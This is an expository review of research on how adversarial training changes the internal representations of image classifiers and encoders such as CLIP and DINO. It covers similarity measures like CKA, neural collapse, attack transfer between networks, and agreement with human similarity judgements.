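The digit experiments and level set traversal test whether a network's prediction stays the same, which can happen even when its representation changes a lot. Suppose a network gives an image of a 3 a score of 10 for "3" and 0 for "5", then gives an altered copy that people read as a 5 scores of 6 and 5. The network still predicts "3", but the representation has moved most of the way to the boundary between the two classes. Tramèr and colleagues state that their argument implies nothing about a network's feature layers, and they contrast it with the matching experiments of Engstrom and colleagues.

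A network can also have a stable representation without separating the classes well. *Rethinking Invariance Regularization in Adversarial Training to Improve Robustness-Accuracy Trade-off* (2024) compares penultimate-layer representations before and after an attack. Penalising any difference between them gave a cosine similarity of 0.9985, but the representations separated the classes relatively poorly. Another method, LBGAT, performed well although its representations changed more under attack.

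Robustness does not determine which content a network ignores. Jacobsen and colleagues (2019) point out that the two are in general independent for a linear representation, R(x) = Ax. Halving every entry of A halves the fastest rate at which R(x) can change with x, but the same changes to x still have no effect on R(x).

The network that turns pixels black or white is an exception among the digit examples because it gives its 1 and its altered 4 the same representation. The two images become identical before the first layer, so they match at every later one. This network resists large pixel changes, but its robustness comes from a fixed processing step that an adversarially trained network doesn't have built in. Testing whether an adversarially trained network also matches these pairs would require comparing the distance between their representations with the distance between those of unrelated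 digits.

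## How does adversarial training arrange images in representation space?

Whether two representations count as close depends on where the network puts ordinary images. If all dogs lie in one small region, a search can get very near a particular dog's representation without reproducing anything specific to that dog. Several studies have measured how far attacks move an image's representation, which images are neighbours and how tightly classes are packed, mostly on small photographs or small subsets of ImageNet.

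### How far a perturbed image moves

In *Neural Population Geometry Reveals the Role of Stochasticity in Robust Perception*, Dapello, Feather and colleagues (2021) attacked each of 100 ImageNet photographs 50 times from random starting points, changing each pixel value by up to 8/255. They measured how wide a cloud each photograph's 50 altered copies formed in the layers of several ResNet-50s. Width is R√D, where R is the cloud's radius and D is the number of dimensions it spreads over. In a standard network, the clouds grew wider with depth. In an adversarially trained network, their width stayed roughly stable, even though the attacks could change pixels by twice the 4/255 limit used in training.

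A network can resist attacks on its labels even without this stability. The clouds also widen in VOneResNet-50, which starts with the same kind of noisy, cortex-like filters as VOneAlexNet. But the noise scatters the representations of the untouched photograph too, and weak attacks don't push the altered copies beyond that scatter.

Ismalej, Cloninger and Mishne (2026), in *Representational Geometry as a Diagnostic for Adversarial Robustness*, compared 48 small networks trained on handwritten digits. They mapped each penultimate-layer representation to a point in three dimensions and divided the distance an attack moved that point by the median distance between unattacked digits. The table shows results for their strongest attack, the fast gradient sign method (FGSM), which changes every pixel by the full budget. "Scaled gradient" is a weaker attack in which only the most sensitive pixel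 changes by that much.

| Attack used in training | Accuracy lost under the FGSM attack | Relative distance moved |
|---|---|---|
| None | 85.6 points | 0.41 |
| Scaled gradient | 72.1 points | 0.30 |
| FGSM | 32.6 points | 0.21 |

Training on the weaker attack improved accuracy about a quarter as much as FGSM training did, but improved stability more than half as much. Accuracy under attack is therefore a poor measure of how far representations move. These results come from tiny networks and single-step attacks, and reducing 64 features to three dimensions can distort distances.

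### Comparing whole arrangements with CKA

Centered kernel alignment (CKA) compares how two sets of representations arrange the same collection of images. The two sets may come from two layers, or from one layer before and after an attack. Put one set in a table X, with a row for each image and a column for each feature, and the other in a table Y. Subtract each column's average. Linear CKA is then

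CKA = ‖YᵀX‖² / (‖XᵀX‖ · ‖YᵀY‖)

where ‖·‖ is the square root of the sum of the squared entries. Equivalently, one can list the dot products of all pairs of images in each set and take the cosine similarity of the two lists. A score of 1 means that both sets have the same pattern of similarities between images, up to an overall scale.

Suppose layer X records an animal's or a car's class and the direction it faces, while layer Y records only the class:

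| Image | X, class | X, direction | Y, class |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dog facing left | 2 | 1 | 2 |
| Dog facing right | 2 | −1 | 2 |
| Car facing left | −2 | 1 | −2 |
| Car facing right | −2 | −1 | −2 |

YᵀX is (16, 0), XᵀX has 16 and 4 on its diagonal and zeros elsewhere, and YᵀY is 16, so CKA is 256/(√272 × 16), or about 0.97. This is close to the maximum of 1, even though the two dogs have identical representations in Y and are half as far apart in X as a dog and a car facing the same way. CKA gives most weight to the directions in which images vary most, so it can stay high when a representation loses the detail that distinguishes two images of one class.

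Cianfarani, Bhagoji and colleagues (2022), in *Understanding Robust Learning through the Lens of Representation Similarities*, cite work by Ding and colleagues in which removing directions that matter for accuracy barely changed the CKA score. Cianfarani and colleagues consider their own use of CKA unaffected, but they found that pairs of images from the same class contribute a large share of the score, although such pairs are a small minority. This share grows with depth, so a high score at late layers may mostly mean that both sets of representations group the images by class.

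CKA also ignores any shift or rescaling applied equally to all images. If an attack moved every representation the same large distance in the same direction, CKA would still be 1, even though each would be far from its original position. Because the choice of measure can change the conclusion, Klabunde and colleagues repeated earlier CKA comparisons with three other measures.

### Clean and attacked images, layer by layer

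Cianfarani and colleagues compared standard and robust networks on CIFAR-10 and two ImageNet subsets, ImageNette and ImageWoof. In the standard networks, CKA between clean and attacked images stayed high in the early layers, which made up as much as a third of the network on the ImageNet subsets, and fell to nearly zero by the last layer. In the robust networks, it stayed high through almost all the layers and dropped only in about the last ten.

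The robust network is least stable under attack in those last layers, which include the penultimate one, where most matching experiments take place. Clean and attacked representations must differ somewhat there, because the robust CIFAR-10 network correctly classified 87.6% of clean test images but only 44.2% of attacked ones. *Rethinking Robust Contrastive Learning from the Adversarial Perspective* (2023) also finds that clean and attacked representations are very similar in robust networks, including those trained without labels.

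Early layers of standard networks retain useful information about attacked images. *On the Robustness of Neural Collapse and the Neural Collapse of Robustness* (Su, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) evaluates a classifier that assigns each attacked CIFAR-10 image to the class with the nearest average representation at an early layer. This classifier was right about 40% of the time, while the attacks reduced the network's own accuracy to zero.

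Robust training also makes distant layers of a network more alike. In standard networks, the similarity measure CKA shows blocks of similar layers, with little similarity between blocks. Cianfarani and colleagues found that these blocks became less distinct as the perturbation budget used in training rose from 2/255 to 16/255, and that widening the network did little to restore them. They interpreted this as a lack of specialisation among layers. Two other similarity measures showed the same trend on a ResNet-18.

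*Internal Representations of Vision Models Through the Lens of Frames* (2022) finds the opposite with a more local measure. It applies CKA to how representations change around each image, and finds that layers differ more after adversarial training. Both findings can be true if the layers group images in broadly the same way but respond differently to small changes in an image. Feature matching depends on those responses, so a high CKA score between an early and a late layer doesn't mean that matching would produce similar pictures at both.

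### What changes during training

In Cianfarani and colleagues' CIFAR-10 networks, the first two of three blocks were close to their final state after ten epochs (passes through the training data). The later layers kept changing, sometimes abruptly. After about 30 epochs, the loss on attacked validation images began to rise while the training loss kept falling, and the later layers moved away from their earlier arrangement.

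The widest network eventually classified 98.9% of attacked training images correctly but only 48.9% of attacked validation images. A network a tenth as wide classified 50.9% and 42.9% correctly, so the extra width mostly helped the network fit its training images. This instability disappeared with TRADES, a variant of adversarial training that combines the loss on clean images with a penalty for giving different outputs to clean and attacked copies.

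Wei, Guo and Wang (2025), in *Identifying and Understanding Cross-Class Features in Adversarial Training*, looked at what overfitting removes. They distinguish features that serve one class from cross-class features, such as wheels, which help to identify both cars and trucks. If g(x) is the representation of an image and W the last layer's weights, each feature j contributes g(x)ⱼWᵢⱼ to the score for class i. Wei and colleagues average these contributions over attacked test images of class i, which gives a list Aᵢ, and compare classes by cosine similarity:

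Cᵢⱼ = Aᵢ · Aⱼ / (‖Aᵢ‖ ‖Aⱼ‖)

Adding up the positive values for all pairs of different classes gives a score for how much the classes share. The table shows this score on CIFAR-10, with accuracy under attack in brackets. The best epoch is the one with the highest accuracy under attack.

| Epoch | Training budget of 8/255 | Training budget of 12/255 | Training budget of 16/255 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tenth | 16.7 (36.9%) | 15.6 (29.8%) | 14.4 (23.8%) |
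| Best | 25.6 (47.8%) | 18.9 (38.7%) | 17.5 (31.3%) |
| Last | 9.0 (42.5%) | 8.7 (34.1%) | 8.4 (28.1%) |

At a perturbation budget of 8/255, the average similarity across the 90 ordered pairs of the ten classes fell from 0.28 to 0.10. Wei and colleagues argue that a feature shared between classes raises the scores of wrong classes as well as the right one, so a network can lower its training loss further by dropping that feature. In support, they show that the average similarity hardly falls when a network learns from another network's graded predictions instead of all-or-nothing labels.

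In their heat maps of one car, the best network attended to the whole vehicle, including the wheels, while the overfitted one attended only to the curved roof. If the overfitted network's representation also lost the wheels, an image could match the car without having wheels. The score doesn't establish this, because it measures only what the last layer uses, not everything in the representation. It does suggest that matching experiments should report when training stopped, since an image may need different content to match the same target at different checkpoints.

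### Neighbours that look alike

Utrera, Kravitz and colleagues (2020), in *Adversarially-Trained Deep Nets Transfer Better*, asked which training images most affect a network's answer to a test image. They took a standard and a robust ImageNet ResNet-50 and retrained the last three blocks of each on the same 3,200 CIFAR-10 images, without attacks. They then used influence functions, which estimate how the loss on a test image z′ would change if a training image z counted slightly more:

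influence = −∇L(z′)ᵀ H⁻¹ ∇L(z)

The gradients are with respect to the network's weights, and H is the matrix of second derivatives of the training loss.

| Result over the CIFAR-10 test images | Robust | Standard |
|---|---|---|
| The most influential training image has the test image's label | 78.6% | 55.1% |
| At least three of the top five have that label | 77.3% | 53.8% |

The two networks' accuracy differed by only about five points, too little to explain the gap. In the printed examples, the robust network's most influential image for a blue car was a similar blue car, while the standard network's was a red truck.

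Influence depends on more than closeness in representation space. For the last layer's weights, the dot product of two images' gradients equals R(z)·R(z′) multiplied by the dot product of their prediction errors. A training image can therefore be influential because its representation is similar or because the network predicts it badly. The percentages count shared labels, so the evidence that the images look alike beyond their labels comes from the examples.

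Robust networks also place related classes near one another. *Clustering Effect of (Linearized) Adversarial Robust Models* (Bai, Yan and colleagues, 2021) averaged the representations of each CIFAR-10 class and measured the distances between these centres. In robust networks, the animal centres were closer to each other than to the vehicle centres, and this grouping was clearer than in standard networks. A cat's representation therefore has to change less to match a dog's than to match a truck's, and a loose match to a dog may only establish that the picture shows some animal.

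### When each class shrinks to a point

Papyan, Han and Donoho (2020), in *Prevalence of Neural Collapse during the terminal phase of deep learning training*, found that networks trained well beyond zero training error settle into a very simple arrangement, which they called neural collapse. It has four parts:

- The representations of all training images in a class converge on the class average.
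- The class averages, measured from the overall average, become equally long and equally far apart in angle. With C classes, the cosine between any two is −1/(C − 1), so ten classes are about 96 degrees apart.
- The last layer's weights for each class point in the same direction as the class average.
- The network assigns each image to the class with the nearest average.

Su and colleagues found that this arrangement did not survive attacks in standard CIFAR-10 networks. Attacked images moved from their own class average to near another, usually at only a small angle from it. With adversarial training, clean and attacked training images collapsed onto the same set of class averages, though the attacked ones remained more spread out.

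With complete collapse, the representation of a training image would depend only on its class, so a match would reveal nothing else about the image. Even with partial collapse, a match has to be closer to show more than a shared class. Suppose two classes are 100 apart and images within a class are typically 5 apart. A search that starts in one class and covers 90% of the distance to a target in the other ends 10 from the target. The result is in the right class, but it may be no closer to the target than many other images of that class.

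Robust training does not always cause collapse. Su and colleagues found roughly ten times as much spread within classes with TRADES as with ordinary adversarial training, even though training had driven both parts of the TRADES loss towards zero. In standard networks, collapse was weaker on test images than on training images, and on test images it was weaker still in robust networks. This is consistent with the work of Engstrom and colleagues, who recovered shapes from photographs outside their network's classes. They could not have done so from a fully collapsed representation.

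Equal angles between classes seem to conflict with the grouping of animals and vehicles that Bai and colleagues observed. The length of training may explain the difference, because Su and colleagues trained for 400 epochs and Bai and colleagues for 200. The decline in shared features that Wei and colleagues measured would also push the classes towards equal spacing. Testing this would require taking both kinds of measurement on one network throughout training.

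### How many dimensions images vary in

Intrinsic dimension is the number of independent ways points can vary. Points along a curved wire have an intrinsic dimension of one, however many coordinates describe them. A common estimate compares each point's distances to its nearest and second-nearest neighbours. For points spread evenly over d dimensions, the median ratio of the second distance to the first is 2^(1/d), which is 2 on a line and about 1.07 in ten dimensions.

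Salvatore and colleagues applied this estimate to the images that a CIFAR-10 network confidently assigns to one class. They got at least 500 for a standard network, about 150 for the most robust ones and about 24 for real photographs. These dimensions are in pixel space and concern labels, but they bear on how far a search must go. Two random values between 0 and 1 differ by 1/6 on average when squared, so two random images of D values have an average squared distance of D/6. If a class filled a flat, unlimited region of d dimensions, a search could remove the difference along all d of them, leaving

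(D − d) / 6

CIFAR-10 images have 3,072 dimensions (D). A 3,060-dimensional region would be about 1.4 from a random image, while a 250-dimensional region would be about 22 away. Real regions are curved and limited in size, but the distance also grew as the dimension fell in the 18 networks tested.

Estimates of intrinsic dimension are unreliable in both their size and their trend across layers. Schulte and Rügamer (2026), in *Rethinking Intrinsic Dimension Estimation in Neural Representations*, prove that the true dimension can't increase from one layer to the next if every layer has a limited rate of change, as in most architectures. Yet the usual estimates rise in the early layers of many networks, and they fall far short of the true value when it is high. Salvatore and colleagues treat their neighbour-based estimates as lower limits, and their main measure, based on how evenly the variance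 is spread, ranks the networks in the same order.

Images that vary along fewer dimensions don't necessarily vary along the same ones as real photographs. Salvatore and colleagues found that the main directions in which the confidently classified images varied were barely closer to those of real photographs than expected by chance.

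## Do different robust networks agree on which images are alike?

If a robust network represents two images alike because of what they show, a separately trained robust network should too. Agreement alone wouldn't prove that the images share content, because networks trained on the same photographs may be insensitive to the same differences. But if the networks disagree, similarity depends on the network as well as the images.

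The usual test runs the same photographs through two networks and compares their representations with CKA. Jones, Springer and colleagues (2022), in *If you've trained one you've trained them all*, argue that this overstates agreement, because many features occur together in photographs. In *A Better Metric of Neural Network Similarity*, Jones (2022) imagines one network that detects cat ears and another that detects cat tails. Most pictures that contain one also contain the other, so the two networks respond to the same pictures and CKA rates them as very similar.

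### Images that carry only one network's features

Jones and colleagues use feature matching to separate features that normally occur together. To compare networks A and B, they:

1. choose a target, such as a cat, and a source from another class, such as a toucan;
2. alter the toucan until its representation in network A matches the cat's;
3. repeat this for many pairs, run all the altered images through both networks and compute CKA.

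If network A relies only on tails, the altered image, called an inverted image, is a toucan with a cat's tail. Network A responds to it as it would to the cat, but network B, which relies on ears, doesn't. Jones gives the settings as 2,000 steps, each with an L2 size of at most 1/8, so the image can move up to 250, nearly twice the distance between two typical photographs.

Across nine architectures trained on ImageNet, CKA averaged 0.67 on ordinary photographs. It was much lower on inverted images, but robust training raised it again. The more robust a network was, the more similar it was to every other architecture, whether or not the other network was robust. Jones and colleagues conclude that robust networks tend towards a universal set of representations, whatever their architecture. If so, researchers could learn about all robust networks by studying one.

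The higher scores can also be explained by how the inverted images look. When an image is inverted through a standard network, network B usually receives something that still looks like the toucan. An image inverted through a robust network usually looks like the cat, and may have ears even if network A hardly uses them. Network B then responds much as it would to the original cat photograph, so the CKA score on inverted images approaches the score on ordinary ones. The higher scores therefore show that images inverted through robust networks contain features that other networks also respond to, but the networks may still differ in how much they rely on each feature.

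### Other measures and other datasets

Klabunde and colleagues tested the universality claim with four similarity measures. All four are unaffected by shifts, rotations, reflections and changes of scale that apply equally to every image.

- Linear CKA compares the overall pattern of similarities between images.
- Procrustes similarity rotates one set of representations to lie as close as possible to the other and measures the remaining distance.
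- Jaccard similarity takes each image's ten nearest neighbours in both networks and divides the number of shared neighbours by the number that appear in either list. If five are shared, the score is 5/15, or 0.33.
- Representation topology divergence compares the shapes of the two clouds of points, such as how they join into clusters and loops.

The study compared seven architectures on the full ImageNet, four on a 100-class subset and seven on CIFAR-10. The training budgets were 0, 0.25, 0.5, 1 and 3, except on CIFAR-10, where the largest was 1 because the images are smaller. The study compared networks only with others trained on the same data at the same budget.

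On inverted images, similarity rose with the training budget on all three datasets. On ordinary photographs, the rise was consistent only on the full ImageNet; on the other two datasets, only Jaccard similarity was significantly correlated with the budget. CKA's known faults therefore don't explain the original result, but it does depend on the dataset.

The exceptions also have weaknesses. The 100-class subset was tested with four architectures, which give only six pairs, and similarity there was high in absolute terms, which leaves less room for a rise. The CIFAR-10 networks varied widely in quality. At a budget of 1, the ResNet-18 classified 86% of untouched images correctly and the ResNeXt-50 only 57%, so some of the low similarity may come from poorly trained networks.

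The appendix describes altering each source image in three steps and keeping the best result, while Jones's code uses 2,000 steps. If that description is literal, many of the inverted images may match their targets only loosely. The study doesn't report the remaining distance between the images and their targets.

In one printed example, Klabunde and colleagues inverted a photograph of a fish through a robust VGG16 and a robust DenseNet-161. Both results acquired the fish's fins and texture but not its dark background. The two networks seem to agree that the fins and texture matter and that a match may omit the background.

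### Similar representations, different labels

If robust networks were strictly universal, they should also give the same labels. Klabunde and colleagues found that as robustness increased, the networks' predictions agreed more on inverted images but less on ordinary photographs.

Lower accuracy could account for part of this fall. The standard ResNet-18 and Wide ResNet-50-4 classify 69.8% and 77.9% of ImageNet photographs correctly, compared with 53.1% and 69.7% for the versions trained with a budget of 3. Two networks disagree whenever only one of them is right, so their agreement can't exceed 100% minus the difference in their accuracies. Agreement is lowest when they are right on as few of the same images as possible and never make the same mistake.

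| Training budget | Lowest possible agreement | Highest possible agreement |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 48% | 92% |
| 3 | 23% | 83% |

Agreement was well below the upper limit, so the widening gap in accuracy didn't force it down. Its position between the two limits rose with robustness, although Klabunde and colleagues consider the lower limit unrealistic. Less accurate networks also have more chances to disagree, because each mistake can be any of 999 wrong labels.

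They next checked whether the disagreements came from a minority of images with very different representations. For the networks trained at a budget of 3, they compared images that two networks labelled the same with images that the two labelled differently. By the three global measures, the representations were even more similar for the images labelled differently. Jaccard similarity was slightly lower for those images, by less than one neighbour out of ten.

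That left the final layer. Suppose network B's representation is a rotated copy of network A's:

R_B(x) = Q R_A(x)

All four measures treat these representations as identical. If network A's final layer has weights W, network B can produce the same class scores with weights WQᵀ, because

WQᵀ R_B(x) = WQᵀQ R_A(x) = W R_A(x)

The representations therefore allow perfect agreement, but training may give network B different final weights and so different labels.

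Klabunde and colleagues removed the final layer of each robust network and trained a new one for 30 epochs on ImageNet, leaving the representation unchanged. The retrained networks were less accurate than the originals and lost some robustness. They still agreed with each other more often than the original robust networks or the standard ones did, even though lower accuracy usually reduces agreement. The exceptions were pairs that included the ResNet-18, whose new layer performed badly.

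The result shows that much of the disagreement comes from the final layer. Klabunde and colleagues suggest that the final layer has too little time to adapt after the earlier layers settle. The training images may also explain the result, since the original final layers were trained on attacked images and the new ones on the standard training set. Retraining the final layers on attacked images would help separate these explanations. Under either one, differing labels are weak evidence that robust networks disagree about matched images, because feature matching at the penultimate layer doesn't use the final layer.

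### Why the direction matters

CKA gives the same score whichever network comes first, but images that match in one network can also match in another without the reverse being true. Suppose network A records shape and colour while network B records only shape. An image that matches a red car in A must be red and car-shaped, so it also matches in B. But an image that matches the red car in B could be a blue car, which A would represent differently.

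Nanda, Speicher and colleagues give an extreme case, a network with the same output for every image. Every match made on another network also matches in this one, but its own matches tell the other network nothing. The score from their tests of typical and worst-case matches, called STIR (similarity through inverted representations), therefore specifies which network makes the matches and which one judges them. If network 1 makes the matches, the score is

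STIR(2 | 1) = CKA(R₂(targets), R₂(matches))

Both sets of representations come from network 2. Jones and colleagues instead compare network 1 with network 2 on the same inverted images, so their score also depends on whether the two networks arrange images in the same way.

The table shows results for ResNet-18s on CIFAR-10. The robust ones had a training budget of 1. The last column shows how often the two networks assigned a matched image the same label. A range in a cell covers both choices of which network makes the matches.

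| Makes the matches | Judges the matches | CKA on ordinary photographs | STIR | Same label on matches |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | Standard | 0.97 | 0.56 to 0.61 | 35 to 52% |
| Robust | Robust | 0.94 | 0.93 to 0.94 | 89 to 90% |
| Standard | Robust | 0.54 | 0.41 | 14% |
| Robust | Standard | 0.54 | 0.51 | 56% |

On ordinary photographs, the two standard networks look slightly more similar to each other than the two robust networks do. Only the matched images show that the standard networks differ in much of what makes images alike to them.

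Which network the match is made on matters most when one network is robust and the other is not. A match made on the standard network can rely on faint patterns that the robust network does not use, and the two networks then give the same label only 14% of the time, compared with about 10% for guessing among ten classes. A match made on the robust network contains visible features that the standard network also uses, so the labels agree 56% of the time. But the standard network also uses faint patterns, which the search does not set to the target's values. Jones and colleagues also found an asymmetric overlap between robust and standard networks, across many architectures.

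The same asymmetry appears between a more robust network and a less robust one. Nanda, Speicher and colleagues trained one network with ten attack steps per image and another with a single step, and the two reached 51.5% and 34.6% accuracy under attack. Matches made on the more robust network scored 0.93 in the less robust one, while matches made on the less robust network scored 0.86 in the more robust one.

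The training method also affects how much robust networks agree. ResNet-18s trained with plain adversarial training, TRADES and MART had similar accuracy and robustness, but shared invariance between the methods was mostly moderate, with scores around 0.5. The scores were much higher with VGG16. This limits the universality claim, because Klabunde and colleagues trained all their robust networks in almost the same way. Their results show how similarity depends on architecture, but not whether different kinds of robust training lead to the same representation.

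These scores describe typical matches, not the worst case. CKA doesn't change when the representations of all the matches shift by the same vector, so a match can lie far from its target in the second network even when the STIR score is high.

### Matches from slightly robust networks carry over best

Springer, Mitchell and Kenyon (2021), in *A Little Robustness Goes a Long Way*, tested individual matches more directly. They took ten ImageNet photographs as targets and 990 others as sources, with no two from the same class. For each of several ResNet-50s with training budgets from 0 to 5, they altered every source towards every target, changing no pixel value by more than 16/255. This gave 9,900 images per network. They then ran each altered image and its target through 12 other networks, none of them adversarially trained, and measured the cosine similarity between the two representations.

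The table shows the average similarity for five of these networks and for all 12. The columns give the training budget of the ResNet-50 used to make the matches.

| Network judging the matches | 0 | 0.1 | 0.5 | 1 | 3 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DenseNet-121 | 0.67 | 0.73 | 0.71 | 0.68 | 0.62 | 0.58 |
| VGG16 | 0.33 | 0.53 | 0.52 | 0.49 | 0.38 | 0.33 |
| EfficientNet-B4 | 0.09 | 0.24 | 0.23 | 0.20 | 0.11 | 0.07 |
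| ViT (a transformer) | 0.07 | 0.20 | 0.21 | 0.20 | 0.12 | 0.09 |
| CLIP | 0.53 | 0.59 | 0.61 | 0.61 | 0.58 | 0.57 |
| Average of all 12 | 0.32 | 0.46 | 0.45 | 0.43 | 0.35 | 0.31 |

The rows are easier to interpret than the columns because unrelated photographs can have a high cosine similarity in some networks. CLIP's higher numbers are therefore not evidence that matches carry over to it better than to ViT.

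Matches carried over best from networks trained with budgets between about 0.1 and 1. Matches from the standard network and from the networks trained with budgets of 3 and 5 did much worse. On CIFAR-10, the peak came at lower budgets, about 0.03 to 0.1 for most networks, and the gains were smaller.

Attacks aimed at a class label followed the same pattern. With the most effective loss, attacks made on the standard ResNet-50 got VGG16 to choose the intended class 40% of the time and ViT 4% of the time. For attacks made on a slightly robust ResNet-50, trained with a budget of 0.1, the rates were 79% and 33%. Springer and colleagues conclude that standard networks share few features with one another, while a slightly robust network shares features with every standard network they tested.

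### Why very robust networks can agree and still transfer poorly

Springer and colleagues' results may be compatible with the finding that robust networks become more alike as their training budgets grow, because all 12 networks used to judge similarity in the cosine-similarity test were standard. As the training budget rises, a ResNet-50 becomes insensitive to more of the faint patterns that standard networks use. Changing a source image to match a target in that ResNet-50 therefore leaves those patterns as they were in the source. A standard network responds to the mismatch, but another robust network is insensitive to the same patterns and may represent the two images as similar.

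The label attacks support this explanation. When Springer and colleagues attacked networks trained at a budget of 3, the attacks succeeded substantially more often when they were made on a more robust ResNet-50. Attacks made on the standard network didn't transfer, even though they were allowed a larger change than these networks had trained against. They don't report the equivalent test for matched representations, so the best evidence that those transfer between robust networks is the STIR score of 0.93 to 0.94 on CIFAR-10.

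The limit on pixel changes probably contributes as well. Changing every value by 16/255 gives an L2 distance of about 24. That is plenty for a standard network, but Engstrom and colleagues found that a robust network's representation stays far from the target's until the change is many times the training budget. For the networks trained with budgets of 3 and 5, a distance of 24 is only about eight and five times the budget. Many of the 9,900 images may therefore not have matched their targets even in the network used to make them, in which case a low score in a second network would not show that the two networks disagree.

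Jones's account fits this explanation. With effectively no limit on the change to the image, similarity to other architectures kept rising with robustness, even when the other network was standard. The two studies also use different scores, so the limit may not fully explain why their results differ. Reporting how close each image came to its target in the first network, or repeating the cosine-similarity test without a limit, would show how much the limit matters.

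*Why Does Little Robustness Help?* (2023) derives a lower limit on how well label attacks transfer between networks. The limit rises when the network used to make the attack is smoother (its gradients change more slowly) and when the two networks' gradients are more similar. This could explain why transfer peaks at a small training budget, if adversarial training first makes the network smoother and then, at larger budgets, makes its gradients less like those of standard networks.

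More recent work finds the same division between robust and standard networks. *Shared Vulnerabilities in Robustness-Optimized Defenses* (Wang, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) studied label attacks on robust classifiers with four architectures, including a ResNet-50 and two transformers. To keep general damage to the image from counting as transfer, the main test limited each pixel change to 4/255 and used only images that every network had classified correctly. Attacks could transfer poorly between a robust and a standard network of the same architecture, but better between robust networks with different architectures. This similarity is a weakness, since an attacker who defeats one robust network may also defeat others. *Causes and Consequences of Representational Similarity in Machine Learning Models* reports more generally that attacks transfer more easily between vision models whose representations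 are more alike.

### Agreement among networks and agreement with people

Robust networks could agree with one another because they have all learned what people see, or because their training has given them the same peculiarities. *Quantifying task-relevant representational similarity using decision variable correlation* (2025) compared nine robust ImageNet networks with each other and with recordings from V4 and IT, two areas of the macaque brain involved in recognising objects. It measured similarity in the information relevant to deciding an image's category. Networks with similar adversarial training but different architectures scored 0.69 on average with one another. However, they were no more similar to the macaque recordings than standard networks were.

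*Stretching Beyond the Obvious* gives another reason not to substitute agreement among networks for human judgement. Its search keeps one of a ResNet-50's class scores close to its value for a reference image, while moving the image as far as possible from the reference at a chosen earlier stage, either the pixels or a layer. People and other networks then try to classify the result. For a robust network, the images were relatively easy to classify when the search maximised the change in pixels, but accuracy fell substantially when it maximised the change in a deep layer. For a standard network, the images became easier to classify as the chosen layer got deeper. The search constrains only a class score, so these images don't match the reference's full representation, but they show that the advantage of robust networks in the metamer experiments doesn't extend equally to every kind of change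 those networks ignore.

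## Do the findings hold for large image encoders and similarity scores?

Most of the matching experiments were done on ImageNet classifiers, which use the representation only to predict a label. Encoders such as CLIP and DINO learn without class labels, and other systems use their representations, or embeddings, directly. A search engine returns the pictures whose representations are closest to the query's, and a vision-language model such as LLaVA passes the representation to a language model, which answers questions about the picture. If an encoder gives two unrelated pictures matching representations, every system built on it will tend to treat them as the same.

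Searches on robust versions of CLIP and DINO produce pictures that resemble the target, as they do on robust classifiers. Among these large encoders, the standard versions provide the clearest examples of unrelated pictures with nearly the same representation.

Systems built on these encoders usually compare representations by cosine similarity. If both representations have length 1, their squared L2 distance is 2 minus twice the similarity, so a similarity of 0.99 corresponds to an L2 distance of about 0.14.

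### How close the reconstructions come

Croce and colleagues trained their label-free robust CLIP with a method called FARE. They trained a second version with TeCoA, which matches attacked ImageNet photographs with their class names. They also applied FARE to DINO, which lacks the text encoder that TeCoA requires. The table shows their cross-check, in which they used each encoder to score the reconstructions made with every other encoder.

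| Encoder used for the search | Score on CLIP | Score on robust CLIP (FARE) | Score on DINO | Score on robust DINO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP | 0.99 | 0.34 | 0.07 | 0.09 |
| Robust CLIP (FARE) | 0.70 | 1.00 | 0.43 | 0.53 |
| DINO | 0.26 | 0.30 | 1.00 | 0.31 |
| Robust DINO | 0.52 | 0.66 | 0.82 | 1.00 |

Every reconstruction scores at least 0.99 under its own encoder, so all the searches came close to their targets. A weak optimiser therefore can't explain why the standard CLIP's reconstructions look like noise and show none of the target's visible content. The robust CLIP's reconstructions match their targets at least as closely and show the target's content.

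The other scores are best compared within a column, because unrelated images may score well above zero on some encoders. On the standard DINO, reconstructions from the robust CLIP scored 0.43 and those from the robust DINO scored 0.82. An image that matches the target almost exactly in the robust CLIP can therefore still differ from it in ways that affect DINO.

CLIP also allows a search for an image whose representation matches that of a sentence. Searches with the robust versions produced recognisable features of famous paintings and public figures, while the standard CLIP again gave mostly noise. The pictures were less realistic than those made from image targets. Croce and colleagues suspect that this is because CLIP places texts and images in separate regions of the shared space. If so, there may be no natural image very close to a sentence. When the search matched many randomly altered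 copies of the picture to the sentence at once, even the standard CLIP gave interpretable results. As with the smoothness penalties used on classifiers, much of that improvement comes from the search rather than the encoder.

Unlike the adversarial search that Nanda and colleagues ran on a robust ResNet-50, none of these searches rewarded images for looking different from their targets. Running that search on a robust CLIP model would be the most direct test of whether the model also matches targets to images that look unrelated to them.

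### Agreement with people's judgements

If robust encoders represent two images similarly because people would find them similar, their similarity scores should agree with human choices. Croce and colleagues tested this on two datasets in which people chose which of two images was more like a reference image. BAPPS contains the small distorted patches that Zhang and colleagues used to fit LPIPS. NIGHTS contains larger synthetic images that differ in features such as pose, perspective, colour, shape and the number of items.

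The table shows how often each metric made the same choice as people. In the attacked columns, an attacker changes the reference image to make the metric choose wrongly. DreamSim combines three encoders, and LipSim is designed to limit how fast its output can change. The CLIP versions here use a convolutional network.

| Metric | Fitted to human choices on | NIGHTS | NIGHTS, attacked at 4/255 | NIGHTS, attacked at L2 of 3 | BAPPS | BAPPS, attacked at 4/255 |
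|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP | – | 87.2% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 68.2% | 0.0% |
| Robust CLIP (FARE) | – | 90.6% | 74.3% | 66.1% | 74.0% | 19.0% |
| Robust CLIP (TeCoA) | – | 92.3% | 81.9% | 78.5% | 74.1% | 26.8% |
| DINO | – | 90.2% | 1.1% | 1.3% | 71.5% | 0.1% |
| Robust DINO | – | 90.9% | 72.2% | 73.2% | 74.4% | 23.7% |
| DreamSim | NIGHTS | 96.2% | 0.5% | 0.9% | 73.1% | 0.0% |
| LipSim, most robust version | NIGHTS | 85.1% | 32.8% | 53.1% | 73.1% | 7.0% |
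| R-LPIPS | BAPPS | 71.6% | 16.2% | 26.9% | 72.8% | 7.0% |

For every architecture tested, robust training improved agreement with people even on unaltered images, even though it made CLIP less accurate at classifying ordinary photographs. Croce and colleagues suggest that robust training suppresses faint patterns that carry little meaning and so gives more weight to features such as shape, which people also rely on.

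The accuracy measured under attack doesn't seem to be inflated by a weak attack. The FARE version's accuracy on NIGHTS stayed at 74.3% whether the attack took 50 steps or 1,000, and a gradient-free attack found no further failures. Larger changes eventually reduced the TeCoA version's accuracy to zero, as they should if the attack works.

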